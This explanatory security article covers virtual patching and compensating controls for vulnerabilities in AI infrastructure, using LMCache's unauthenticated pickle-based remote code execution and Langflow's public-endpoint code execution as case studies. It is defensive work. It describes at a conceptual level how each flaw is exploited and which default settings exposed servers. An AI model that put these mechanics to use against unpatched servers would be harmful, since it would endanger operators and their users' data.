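# Virtual patching and compensating controls for AI vulnerabilities awaiting vendor fixes

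## What a virtual patch and a compensating control are

Virtual patches and compensating controls are temporary safeguards for a computer system with a known security flaw that its operator cannot yet repair. The usual repair is a new version of the software. Until the operator installs it, the flaw stays in the running program, and anyone who learns how to exploit it can attack the system. Operators therefore make the flaw harder to reach, for example with a filter that rejects dangerous requests or a rule that lets fewer machines connect. The practice is older than today's AI systems, and most of its vocabulary comes from protecting ordinary websites and office networks.

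### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone break its security policy, meaning the written or assumed rules about who may do what with it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) takes its version of this definition from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who find flaws work with software makers. Programming mistakes can create vulnerabilities, but so can careless settings and changes in a system's surroundings. One argument the paper cites is that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities until somebody invented aeroplanes. An exploit is a working method of attack, often a short program, that uses a vulnerability. A product can contain a vulnerability for years before anyone writes an exploit for it.

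Spring and colleagues distinguished fixes from mitigations. A fix, which they also call remediation, removes the vulnerable code with a patch or retires the vulnerable system. A mitigation leaves the code in place but makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful. Their examples are dividing a network into segments and filtering the traffic that reaches the program. They expected machine learning to need both, as every other sector does.

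Not everyone distinguishes mitigation from remediation. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "mitigate" for both installing a patch and adding a firewall. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, uses the word more narrowly. Its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) warns that the terms are not interchangeable and that even a fully mitigated vulnerability still exists until it is remediated. The narrower usage is safer for operators, because under the broad one they cannot tell from the word "mitigated" whether the flaw is gone. "Permanent fix" below means a change that removes the vulnerability itself.

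A virtual patch is a mitigation that blocks attempts to exploit one particular vulnerability without changing the application's source code. The standard description comes from the *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on web security. It describes a layer that inspects each request on its way to the application, then blocks and records any request that matches the pattern of the attack. Today this layer is most often a web application firewall (WAF), a filter in front of a web service. According to OWASP's *Virtual Patching Best Practices*, the term was coined by vendors of intrusion prevention systems, which watch network traffic for attacks, and people have also called the technique "external patching" and "just-in-time patching".

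The name "virtual patch" is slightly misleading, because the vulnerable software has not been patched. OWASP tells business owners that the technique gains them time but may not give them a complete fix. It works best against injection flaws, where an attacker puts commands into a field meant for data, because these requests tend to look different from legitimate ones. The discussion of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, covers how people write the filter rules and what the rules miss. In its cheat sheet, OWASP argues for accepting an imperfect filter because halving the attack surface in ten minutes is better than removing all of it in 48 hours. This rule of thumb assumes that attackers will not use the remaining half.

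The term "compensating control" comes from auditing and compliance. A control is any safeguard or countermeasure, and NIST publishes baselines, which list the controls that a system of a given sensitivity should have. NIST's online glossary defines *compensating controls* as safeguards that an organisation uses instead of those in the baseline and that give "equivalent or comparable protection". An older entry, *compensating security control*, explicitly includes management and operational measures as well as technical ones, so a compensating control may be a procedure or a person assigned to check something. Security staff use the term more loosely for whatever they do when they cannot install a fix that a policy, contract or regulator requires.

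In an invented example, a translation agency runs its own AI server, which has a web address for importing new models. The vendor announces that a stranger can overwrite files on the machine by sending an import request with a specially made file name, and promises a new version in three weeks. The agency's engineer adds a rule to the filter in front of the server. This rule is a virtual patch, and it refuses any import request whose file name contains anything except letters and digits.

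The agency's contracts with its customers also require it to repair serious flaws within 14 days, and it is going to miss that deadline. With the customers' consent, it instead allows only two office computers to reach the server and has an employee read the server's log every evening. These two measures are compensating controls. The access restriction doesn't depend on file names, so it would hold back an attack through another flaw just as well.

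"Virtual patch" describes how a measure works, while "compensating control" describes what it stands in for. The filter rule would have been both if the customers had agreed to accept it in place of the missed deadline. If the new version had arrived on day ten, the agency would have had no broken promise to make up for, and the rule would have been only a virtual patch. Reading the log can never be a virtual patch, because it blocks nothing.

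### The parts of a deployed AI system

Which of these measures an operator can use depends on where in the system the flaw is. Spring and colleagues pointed out that a machine-learning system is much more than its algorithm, and that the parts that collect data, process it or monitor the results can each introduce a vulnerability. Systems built on language models have their own set of parts, and a single request passes through most of them.

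A request may first reach an AI gateway, a server that passes an organisation's requests to several model providers and stores the access keys for them. If the organisation runs its own model, the request goes to an inference server, which loads the model (a large file of numbers produced by training) and computes an answer. A cache keeps intermediate results so that the server does not have to process the same text twice. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its output through tools, such as a function that reads a file or runs a command. A sandbox is a closed-off environment in which those commands run, which limits the damage a harmful one can do elsewhere.

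| Part | What the operator can usually change | What usually needs the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model to run, its standing instructions, filters on what goes in and comes out | The training of a model that the vendor hosts |
| Inference server | Who may connect, which optional features are on, the rights of the account it runs under | The program's code |
| Cache | Whether to use one, and which machines can reach it | The way it reads and checks stored data |
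| Gateway | Its users, the keys it holds, the filter in front of it | The way it checks users and handles requests |
| Agent and tools | Which tools are available, and which actions need a person's approval | The code that checks and carries out tool calls |
| Sandbox | Network and file access, within the settings on offer | The barrier itself |

Much of this software is open source, so an operator with the skill could edit the code too, but they would then have to test and maintain a private version, which few want to do. Temporary measures therefore come almost entirely from the middle column. For a service that runs entirely in a vendor's cloud, that column contains only the settings the vendor provides.

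### Three things people call "AI vulnerabilities"

Some AI vulnerabilities are flaws in the software around a model, such as an inference server that loads a file without checking it or a gateway that accepts requests without a key. These are ordinary programming or configuration mistakes. Spring and colleagues saw no difficulty in handling them by the established methods, in which someone corrects the code and users install the new version. Their example was a memory-handling mistake in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library.

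Weaknesses in a model's own behaviour are harder to deal with. CERT/CC published a note on classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can craft inputs that make such a classifier give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing. There is no faulty line of code to correct, and Spring and colleagues observed in a 2020 paper that researchers had quickly shown most of the advice on defence to be inadequate. Language models have since introduced a similar weakness, in which a model follows an instruction hidden in a web page or document as if its user had written it. The case of MS-Agent, a framework for building agents, bears on whether anyone can patch such behaviour at all.

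People also use the phrase for flaws that an AI has found in ordinary software. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser before release by running Anthropic's Mythos model on it. These flaws are the same as those found by other means and are fixed the same way, but more of them turn up at once and defenders have less time to respond.

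Most of the cases below concern the software around a model.

### How to read a CVE number and a CVSS score

Public advisories identify a flaw by its number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The TensorFlow mistake is CVE-2018-10055. The first number is normally the year in which somebody reserved the entry or made the flaw public, and the second is a serial number. Each CVE number identifies a flaw in a product, so it is the same for every company running the faulty version.

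The CVE catalogue began in 1999 and held about 140,000 entries by August 2020, according to Spring and colleagues. Allani (2026) reports in *Harnessing AI for Patch Prioritization and Zero Day Response* that it gained another 48,185 in 2025, 20.6% more than it gained the year before. It is still incomplete. Mistakes in one operator's settings generally get no CVE number, and CERT/CC tracked the classifier weakness only under an internal number. A missing CVE number is therefore poor evidence that a product is safe.

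The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can exploit it over a network, without an account and without help from a user, and if a successful attack would do more damage. The score in an advisory normally describes the flaw in general. It doesn't account for whether a particular operator's server faces the internet or has a filter in front of it, so scoring the risk that remains after a mitigation is a separate task.

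Automatic scanners can also miss a virtual patch. Many identify which version of a program is running and look up the CVE numbers for that version, as Spring and colleagues describe. A virtual patch doesn't change the version, so the scanner keeps reporting the flaw, which is still in the program's code.

### Why a fix may be missing

The simplest reason a patch is unavailable is that the vendor is still writing it. Souppaya and Scarfone note that news of a vulnerability can come out days, weeks or months before the patch. The risk usually rises when the news comes out, because attackers then know where to look.

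A fix may also exist but not yet be installed. Operators wait for a scheduled outage, test the new version, or update other programs that depend on the old one. In heavily regulated fields, the manufacturer may forbid customers to update before it has finished its own certification. There are good reasons for these delays, since a hasty update can break a working service and occasionally a patch doesn't correct the flaw. But waiting is riskier than it used to be. In a column for SC Media, Itai Goldman, co-founder of the company Miggo Security, said his team used Anthropic's Claude Code to study a security release of Drupal, a system for running websites. They had a working attack 51 minutes after the patch came out, and a human researcher had to step in only once, when the model got stuck. Goldman, whose company sells security products, guesses that an expert without AI would have needed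 at least a couple of days. Even if that guess is too high, operators who take a week to update could be exposed to such an attack for most of that week.

Sometimes a researcher reports a vulnerability but the vendor considers the behaviour intended, for instance because it expects customers to run the product only on a private network. Under the CVE rules that Spring and colleagues quote, an issue counts as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. Otherwise, the decision lies largely with the organisation that assigns the CVE number. A product can therefore receive a CVE number against its vendor's wishes, but the number does not oblige the vendor to change the code.

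Finally, the vendor may abandon the product, in which case no patch will come. Souppaya and Scarfone advise operators of such systems to plan lasting protections, reassess them periodically, and consider whether the system is still worth the cost of protecting.

### Exposed, mitigated, fixed

The exposure window runs from when someone can exploit a vulnerability until the permanent fix is in place. Goldman's SC Media column divides that window in two. A system is "unpatched and exposed" while an attacker can still reach and use the flaw, and "unpatched and mitigated" once a temporary measure blocks the attack. He compares two companies that each take four days to install a patch. One has a tested restriction working within four hours, while the other leaves the flaw exposed for all four days. A report that counts only days to patch shows them as equal.

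FedRAMP's official definitions (2026) distinguish partial from full mitigation. A vulnerability is partially mitigated if the likelihood or potential impact of an attack has been reduced but a risk of exploitation remains. It is fully mitigated once either the likelihood or the impact is negligible, even though the flaw remains and a scanner can still detect it. A vulnerability that goes too long without full mitigation becomes an "accepted vulnerability", regardless of what the provider intended to do about it.

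These rules, which become mandatory for certified cloud services on 7 December 2026, distinguish full mitigation from a permanent fix. FedRAMP (2026) explained in a June notice that, for many flaws, a provider may stop at mitigation once attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. If attackers are known to have already used a flaw, however, FedRAMP expects the permanent fix by a set date, even if the provider has fully mitigated the flaw.

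A system can also lose its protection when someone switches off a filter that was causing complaints, or restores a server from a backup made before the patch. Souppaya and Scarfone therefore want operators to keep checking that a measure is still in place, and to set one deadline for installing the permanent fix and another for removing the mitigation afterwards. But the OWASP cheat sheet notes that many people leave their virtual patches running after the real fix, because the filter logs attacks better than the application does.

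## LMCache: restricting who can reach a vulnerable port

On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed a critical vulnerability in LMCache, an open-source program that speeds up language-model servers. Anyone who could send a single network message to an LMCache server could run commands on it without logging in. JFrog scored the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, at 9.8 out of 10 for a server that other machines can reach. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the flaw was in every version from 0.3.9, released in October 2025, to 0.5.5, the latest at the time, and in the test versions of 0.5.6, so there was no fixed version to install.

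The final 0.5.6 release fixed the vulnerability at most nine days later. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a partly machine-written entry from a threat-intelligence service, listed that version as available on 16 October. LMCache had not published its own advisory on the day of the disclosure. The GitHub advisory behind OffSeq's entry lists versions from 0.3.9 up to, but not including, 0.5.6 as affected.

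Neither The Hacker News nor OffSeq reported any attacks using the flaw. This is weak reassurance, because JFrog's advisory gives operators no way to tell whether someone has already broken into their server.

### Why a cache has a network port

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it reuses while processing the rest of the text. An inference server keeps these results (the "KV cache") in the memory of its graphics processor (GPU), where space is scarce. LMCache moves them to ordinary memory or disk and lets several inference servers share them. If fifty employees ask about the same long contract, the servers can process it once instead of fifty times. *LMCache* (Cheng, Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 15 times the throughput when the software is combined with vLLM, a popular open-source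 inference server.

LMCache began as a library inside the inference server, where it needed no port. Its developers now call that layout deprecated in *Legacy (In-Process Mode)* and recommend "multiprocess mode", which runs the cache as a separate server. They say this keeps a cache fault from crashing the model and lets several copies of vLLM on one machine share a cache.

LMCache's multiprocess server opened a network port, 5555 by default, and exchanged messages over it using a library called ZeroMQ. The vLLM processes that run the model, known as workers, used the port to register with the cache and to store and fetch data. The server required no password or key, so it could not distinguish a worker from any other program that connected.

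### How reading a message can run code

The missing login was a bigger problem because the server decoded one type of message with pickle, Python's built-in format for turning objects into bytes and back. A pickle is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call a function by name. Python allows this by design because complicated objects can't be rebuilt without it. Whoever writes the bytes chooses the function, so a stranger can choose one that runs commands.

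LMCache messages were mostly encoded in MessagePack, a format for plain data such as numbers, text and lists. OffSeq explains that a message could also include a special field, which the server decoded with pickle. LMCache's *Request Transport* identifies the pickled object as a "device wrapper", which tells the cache where to find a worker's data in GPU memory.

The server checked the type of each message only after decoding its contents, when any hidden command had already run. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes the same order of events in LMDeploy, another inference server, which checked whether an object was of the expected type only after pickle had built it.

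Security researchers knew about this combination of ZeroMQ and pickle well before October 2026. Oligo Security, which calls the pattern "ShadowMQ", had found it in inference software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft as well as in vLLM and SGLang. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that developers had copied code files from one project to another. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the pattern back to CVE-2024-50050, a flaw in Meta's framework for its Llama models. Copying makes such a flaw harder to get rid of because each project has to fix its own copy. Each copy also gets its own CVE number, so an operator who looks up one product won't learn about the others.

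Developers can also repeat the mistake without copying anyone. LMDeploy called a ready-made function that receives a ZeroMQ message and unpickles it, so the word "pickle" doesn't appear in that line of code. CERT/CC, writing about similar flaws in SGLang, advised maintainers not to use pickle functions at all.

vLLM's older engine, which has been off by default since version 0.8.0, had an unsafe channel between machines. According to *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, the maintainers decided not to repair that engine and told its remaining users to rely on a secure network, which makes restricting access a permanent measure for them.

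### One setting decided who could attack

LMCache binds to localhost by default, which means it accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. An operator can choose a different address when starting the server. If that address is 0.0.0.0, the server accepts connections on every network interface the machine has, so any computer that can send traffic to the machine can connect.

The project's example file for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines, used 0.0.0.0. Operators who started from that file exposed the port without deciding to. The official container images also ran LMCache as root, so an intruder would have had full rights inside the container.

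The example had little need for such an open setting. LMCache's *Deployment Guide* describes the intended layout as one cache server per machine, shared by that machine's vLLM containers. The setting is probably open because the containers find the cache through the machine's own network address, as the guide's architecture notes describe. A server listening on that address also accepts connections from other machines unless something blocks them.

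### What operators could do before the fix

A virtual patch was not promising here. The filter in front of a website is built to parse web requests, but LMCache's port carried ZeroMQ messages. Genuine workers sent pickles when they registered, so a filter that rejected every pickle would have blocked them. According to a June guide (LMCache, 2026), workers also pickled cached data and sent it through the same socket when they could not share memory with the server. A filter would therefore have had to tell harmless pickles from harmful ones, which is difficult to do reliably. JFrog's interim advice was instead to restrict who could connect to the port.

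**Binding the port to the local machine** stops attacks from any other computer, which makes it the strongest of the interim measures. A program already running on the same machine can still connect, including a vLLM process that an attacker has taken over.

Operators who run one cache per machine lose almost nothing by limiting LMCache to a local address. Their containers do have to share the machine's network, because a container normally has its own private localhost, and sharing gives up some of the separation that containers provide. A company whose machines all use one central cache can't keep that setup until it installs the fix. In the meantime, each machine needs its own cache and may have to process text that another machine has already processed. A local address also stops cache servers from passing cached data directly to each other, because one of the ports for this uses the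 same address setting, according to LMCache's *Configuration Reference*.

Operators should also test the binding from a second machine, because a setting can fail silently. This happened in vLLM with CVE-2025-47277, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) also scores at 9.8. Operators could enter a private address for a port that carried cached data between machines. But according to vLLM's explanation, reproduced by Miggo, the underlying library, PyTorch, opened the port on every interface regardless. PyTorch's developers considered this intentional. vLLM's developers then added a workaround that forced the port onto the private interface.

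JFrog accepted keeping the port on a trusted cluster network as an alternative for operators who need several machines to share a cache. This blocks access from the internet and the rest of the company while letting the machines share the cache. But everything else on the cluster network can still reach the port. Many companies run dozens of unrelated programs in one cluster, and a flaw in any of them could let an attacker connect to the port. A separate network for the model servers would reduce this risk but add equipment or configuration to maintain.

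An operator can use a firewall to accept connections only from chosen machines, such as those running vLLM. JFrog warned that this lowers the risk without removing it, because any host that can still connect can run code. The LMCache server requires no key, and the firewall does not restrict what the allowed machines send.

This matters because the permitted machines are the ones that handle requests from users. Suppose a company allows ten vLLM machines to reach its central cache, and an attacker breaks into one of them through some other flaw. The attacker can then take over the cache server, which all ten machines depend on. If each machine had only a local cache, the same break-in would not give the attacker this route to the other nine.

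Someone also has to update the firewall rules when the company adds or replaces machines. Sharing between cache servers uses ports besides 5555, and the operating system picks one of them at random unless the operator fixes its number. A rule that opens only port 5555 will break the sharing, and an administrator in a hurry may respond by opening far more than necessary.

Operators could also run LMCache under an ordinary user account instead of root. An attacker could still get in and run commands, but with fewer rights, which makes it harder to alter the system or break out of the container. Root inside a container is not automatically root on the machine, but the Docker command in the *Deployment Guide* gives the LMCache container the machine's network and shared memory, so the container is less isolated than usual. Machines can still share a cache after the change, though the new account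 needs permission to use the GPU and the shared memory. The change doesn't protect the cached data, because the LMCache process must be able to read it to work.

LMCache doesn't open the port when it runs inside a single vLLM process instead of as a separate server. Operators could go back to that layout or turn LMCache off, and accept slower answers or higher computing costs for a while. This may have been the simplest choice for a company with one vulnerable server and no easy way to restrict access to it.

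These measures apply only to port 5555. The administrative web server in LMCache 0.5.5 used another port and listened on every interface by default, so an operator could have closed 5555 and still left the other port open. On 6 October, the day before JFrog's disclosure, one GitHub user filed six more security reports about LMCache. The user alleged that strangers could read different customers' cached data and that several network services would run commands without a login. The Hacker News noted that the maintainers had not confirmed the reports. Even so, they were a good reason to close every port that the workers did not need.

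Restricting ports does not stop attacks sent to a service that users are supposed to be able to reach. Before version 0.30.0, released on 22 September, vLLM had a flaw (CVE-2026-105756) that let a single malformed request crash it when it was connected to LMCache's multiprocess server. The flaw does not let anyone run code. The request goes to vLLM itself, so even fully isolating the cache would not have prevented the crash.

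### What version 0.5.6 changed

OffSeq's entry lists changes to LMCache's code and default settings. An operator could have made the settings changes in advance.

| | Up to 0.5.5 | What an operator could do in the meantime | From 0.5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding of worker messages | Pickle for one type of field | Nothing, short of editing the code | MessagePack, with a list of permitted types |
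| Address in the example deployment | Every interface | Bind to the local machine | Local machine only |
| Account in the official containers | Root | Choose an ordinary account | Ordinary account |
| Default address of the administrative web server | Every interface | Block its port | Local machine only |

The first row is the permanent fix. A MessagePack message cannot specify a function for Python to call, and the server rejects field types that are not on the list. An attacker therefore can no longer exploit this flaw on an updated server, even if the firewall lets them reach the port. The other rows help protect LMCache against undiscovered flaws.

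Servers updated to the new format reject the old pickled wrappers, so the developers tell operators to upgrade workers and servers together. With one cache per machine, an operator can take the machines out of service and upgrade them one at a time. A company with a central cache has to update all of its workers at about the same time as the server, and will probably want to schedule an outage. Until it upgrades, it still needs the temporary restrictions.

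Some restrictions should stay in place after the upgrade. LMCache's current documentation describes API keys for authenticating workers, but the server requires a key only if the operator has set one. Keys and data also travel unencrypted by default, so anyone who can watch the network traffic could copy a key. The developers therefore still advise keeping the port on a trusted network. They give the same advice about an optional feature that runs Python code sent to the administrative web server. The feature is off by default, and they tell operators to treat it as full remote code execution.

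LMCache's Kubernetes example now binds to the local machine, but the quick-start command in its command reference still uses 0.0.0.0 and sets no key. With the fixed version, a stranger who finds such a server can't run code through the pickle flaw, but may still be able to send it the requests a worker could, including one that clears the cache.

### How often these restrictions are missing

The best-known figures on AI software that strangers can reach are for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (May 2026) reported that a single flaw likely affected more than 300,000 servers worldwide. The flaw, which the security company Cyera named Bleeding Llama, lets a stranger read a server's memory over the network. That memory may contain access keys and other users' conversations.

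The figure is an estimate of servers at risk. An attacker may not have been able to get into all of them, since some may have run a corrected version or sat behind a login that the operator added. Even if only a tenth were open, that would be 30,000 servers.

Ollama resembles LMCache in that its programming interface comes without a login and its Windows application listens only on the local machine. A stranger can reach that application only if someone has changed the address it listens on or forwarded traffic to it. Someone might do this, for example, to use a model on an office computer from a laptop. The article recommends a firewall and an authentication proxy, a program in front of the server that checks who is making a request.

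Other software can expose a port even if the operator changes no network settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes a mode of the inference program KTransformers that opened a ZeroMQ port on every interface, required no login, and used pickle to decode whatever arrived. Switching on that mode exposed the port to every network the machine was on.

Counts of servers on the public internet are a poor guide to risks like the one in LMCache. A cache server usually runs inside a company's cluster, where outside scans can't reach it but every other program in the cluster may be able to connect. Operators have to look for these ports from inside the cluster, ideally from a machine that should not have access to the cache.

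## Langflow: blocking one kind of request

Langflow is a tool for building AI applications by connecting components on a screen. On 17 March 2026 its developers published an advisory for CVE-2026-33017, a flaw that let a stranger run code on a Langflow server by sending it one request. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) scores the flaw 9.3 and lists every version up to 1.8.1 as affected. The Hacker News reported that the fix was available only in a development version. Operators could write a virtual patch because Langflow, unlike LMCache's vulnerable port, accepts ordinary web requests.

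Attacks began within 20 hours, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Sysdig, a cloud security company, had set up deliberately vulnerable Langflow servers to see who would attack them. About five hours after the first attempt, one attacker was copying the servers' environment variables, where a real Langflow server usually keeps its database passwords and access keys. Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from only six addresses, and it suspects four belonged to one operator. These figures don't measure how many servers attackers broke into.

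The copy of the advisory in OSV, last changed eleven minutes after publication, includes a complete working example of the exploit. The attackers therefore needed less skill than Sysdig implies by stressing that no public exploit code existed at the time. On 10 February, before the advisory was published, *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) had already described the flaw and outlined an attack. An operator who added a filter rule in March could therefore have been protecting a server that someone had already broken into. Sysdig advised operators of exposed servers to replace their keys and passwords as a precaution.

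### Why Langflow could not simply require a login

A Langflow workflow, or "flow", consists of connected components. Some components contain Python code, and Langflow is designed to run code that its logged-in users supply. The owner of a flow can also share it through a chat page called the Shareable Playground. This page sends its requests to an endpoint, a web address where a program accepts a particular kind of request. The endpoint, `build_public_tmp`, does not require a login.

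The endpoint was supposed to load the shared flow from Langflow's database and run it. But a request could include a complete flow definition in a field named `data`. If it did, Langflow used that definition instead of the stored one and ran any Python code in it without a sandbox. Anyone who knew the address of a shared flow could therefore make Langflow run their own code.

Langflow's developers had fixed an earlier, similar flaw in a different endpoint, CVE-2025-3248, by requiring a login. The Hacker News quoted Aviral Srivastava, the researcher who reported the new flaw on 26 February, as saying that a login requirement would break public flows because this endpoint exists to serve people without accounts. He said the fix was instead to remove the `data` parameter from the endpoint, so that a public flow could run only the definition stored on the server. Visitors could still chat, because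 the endpoint receives their messages in a separate field.

### Three possible rules

An operator can't remove a parameter from Langflow without editing its code, but can put a filter or proxy in front of it to check requests before passing them on. Any office computer or other program that can connect directly to Langflow's port can bypass those checks, so the operator also needs a firewall that lets only the proxy connect.

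The simplest rule blocks the endpoint:

```
if the path begins with /api/v1/build_public_tmp/
    reject the request
```

Blocking every request to this endpoint stops the attack whatever the request contains, and the filter only has to check the address. It also disables every shared playground, including any that a company uses to offer customers a chatbot, but doesn't affect operators who share no flows. Sysdig recommended restricting access to the endpoint, or turning off public flow building, until a fixed version was available.

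The rule leaves another way in on servers that use Langflow's auto-login. This setting, on by default at the time, gave any visitor administrator rights without a password. The visitor could then run code through Langflow's normal features without using the flaw. Unsharing all flows was not enough either, because the visitor could create a new public one. Operators therefore also had to turn auto-login off. According to Langflow's release notes, the official packages have turned it off by default only since version 1.13, released in October 2026.

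A narrower rule blocks only requests that contain the dangerous field:

```
if the path begins with /api/v1/build_public_tmp/
   and the request has a body
    if the filter cannot parse the body
        reject the request
    if the body has a field named "data"
        reject the request
```

This rule is the closest imitation of Srivastava's fix, and in principle visitors can go on chatting. However, a corrected server can ignore the `data` field and answer the rest of the request, whereas the filter rejects the whole request. If the genuine playground page also sends `data`, this rule breaks the playgrounds, as the first one does. CIRCL's *GHSA-V5FF-9Q35-Q26F* (2026), a later advisory on the same endpoint, republished by Luxembourg's computer security response centre, suggests that the page did send it in the version the researcher tested.

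A proxy that can edit requests could avoid this problem by deleting the field and forwarding the rest. The code that Levin reproduces loads the stored flow when the field is missing, so the playground should still work, though the operator would have to test it. Not every filter can edit request bodies. The rule also does nothing about flaws that don't involve this field, and it requires auto-login to be off for the same reason as the first rule.

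The third rule puts a login in front of the whole server:

```
if the visitor has not logged in at the proxy
    reject the request
```

This keeps strangers away from the vulnerable endpoint and everything else on the server, including flaws that nobody has found yet. But it also shuts out anonymous visitors, which Srivastava objected to. Anyone who can log in can still use the flaw, including an attacker with one stolen employee password.

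His objection is weaker for a single operator than for Langflow's developers, who had to consider everyone using the product. If a company knows that only its own staff use its playgrounds, the rule adds an extra login for each of them. A company with a public chatbot can't use the rule, but it could block the endpoint on the first evening, accept that the chatbot is down, and switch to deleting the field once somebody has checked that the chatbot works without it.

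### Allowlist and denylist rules

A denylist rule blocks only the input it describes, while an allowlist rule blocks everything except the valid input it describes. OWASP illustrates both with a field in an online shop that should contain only a number. The allowlist rule accepts only digits, and the denylist rule rejects the quotation mark used in the published attack.

OWASP considers denylist rules quicker to write but easier to evade. Allowlist rules protect better, but someone has to work out what every field should contain, which is impractical for a large site that changes often. OWASP therefore suggests using allowlist rules selectively, where an advisory has identified a flaw.

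It also warns against rules that match only one published exploit. In the Langflow attacks, the first wave that Sysdig recorded came from four addresses using a scanning tool that put its own name in every request. A rule blocking that name would have stopped all four, but it would have missed the attackers who arrived in the following hours with their own scripts and looked for passwords. Searching requests for suspicious Python commands would be only a little better, since a programmer can write the same action in many ways.

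The rule against the `data` field is also a denylist rule, but a much stronger one. The attacker has to use that field to get code into Langflow, and the rule applies whatever code the field contains.

An allowlist for this endpoint would accept only the fields that a visitor needs, such as the chat message. OWASP advises operators to learn what normal input looks like from their logs. But if genuine playground pages sent `data`, an operator working only from the logs would allow that dangerous field. Someone who understands the flaw therefore has to review the list before it takes effect.

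### When the filter and the program disagree

A filter parses a request to decide whether to let it through, and the program behind it then parses the same request again, often with different software. The results can differ if a character can be encoded in several ways or the request contains the same field twice. For example, the filter might use the first copy of the field and the program the second. If the filter approves a request on one interpretation and the program acts on another, an attack can get past a rule that looks correct.

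To deal with this, OWASP's example rule for the online shop first converts the request to a standard form by decoding special characters, tidying the path and changing everything to lower case. It also rejects any request in which the field does not appear exactly once. A rule for Langflow needs similar care with both the path and the body. Rejecting whatever the filter can't parse, as in the pseudocode above, is safer than letting it through, although it may occasionally block a genuine visitor.

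A proxy that deletes the field can avoid some of the problem by building a new request from the data it parsed, instead of forwarding the original with the field removed. Langflow then receives only what the proxy parsed.

### From a trial to blocking

OWASP divides virtual patching into six phases: preparation, identification, analysis, patch creation, testing, and follow-up. During preparation, before there is a flaw to patch, the operator installs the filter, agrees with managers that urgent rules can skip the usual approval process, and starts recording complete requests. Standard web server logs omit the request body, so they would not show whether Langflow's visitors were sending the `data` field.

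When a flaw becomes public, the operator identifies the affected servers and works out whether a filter can recognise the attack. Sometimes even specialists are unsure. In May 2026 Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, was still investigating whether it could block attacks on three serious flaws in common web-development software without breaking its customers' applications.

Testing begins in log-only mode, in which the filter records the requests it would have blocked but lets them through. For the narrow Langflow rule, a few real conversations would be enough to show whether the playground page sends the field. Cloudflare's *Changelog for managed rulesets* describes a similar practice, in which new rules come out on a seven-day cycle and start in logging mode.

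But a rule in log-only mode doesn't stop attacks, and a week is too long when attackers arrive in 20 hours. Cloudflare makes exceptions for this reason. Its *WAF Release* (2026) lists four new rules that moved from logging to blocking on 25 August, and an emergency rule, released the next day, that blocked requests from the start. A Langflow operator could shorten the trial by replaying recorded requests through the rule, which some filter tools support, or keep the whole endpoint blocked while testing the narrow rule on a copy of the server.

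The operator then tries the attack against the protected copy. If it gets through, OWASP advises returning to the analysis phase. A successful block shows only that the rule stops this version of the attack, so the operator should also try variations of the request. The operator should then hold an ordinary conversation in each shared playground to check that nothing else has broken. These tests are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the rule.

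After that, the operator switches the rule to blocking. Customers of a filtering service may have to do this themselves. Fastly's *Added virtual patch for CVE-2026-9082 (Unauthenticated SQL Injection in Drupal)* (2026) announced that a rule was available in customers' accounts and gave the steps for activating it. A customer who stopped reading before the steps could have assumed the protection was already on.

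OWASP wants operators to track the rule in the same system as their ordinary patches and to run reports on how often it blocks something. For attacks that the rule misses, Sysdig recommends watching what the server does afterwards, for example whether it reads password files or connects to unfamiliar machines. Sysdig sells software that does this. The method works whichever flaw the intruder used, but it can detect the intruder only after they have started running commands.

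### When to remove the rule

An operator can remove a virtual patch after installing the fixed version, but sources disagreed on which version of Langflow that was. The release notes for 1.8.2 mentioned a fix for the flaw, and both GitHub's advisory database and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) treated that version as safe. Langflow's own advisory gave the fixed version as 1.9.0, which had not come out.

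In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, JFrog researchers Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) report that they could not find the fix in the code changes in 1.8.2. They then ran the public exploit against the Python package and the official container image, and it worked on both. They published this on 26 March, eight days after Sysdig had seen the first attacks. Anyone who had upgraded to 1.8.2 and removed the blocking rule would have exposed the server to attack again while believing it was fixed.

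No fixed stable version was available, so Engelberg and Ouzan recommended a development build, 1.9.0.dev18, on which the exploit failed. The Hacker News had named an earlier build, dev8, as fixed, but NVD's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) lists every build from dev0 to dev11 as affected. Development builds can also contain unfinished changes, so some operators may reasonably have preferred to stay on a stable version protected by a well-tested rule.

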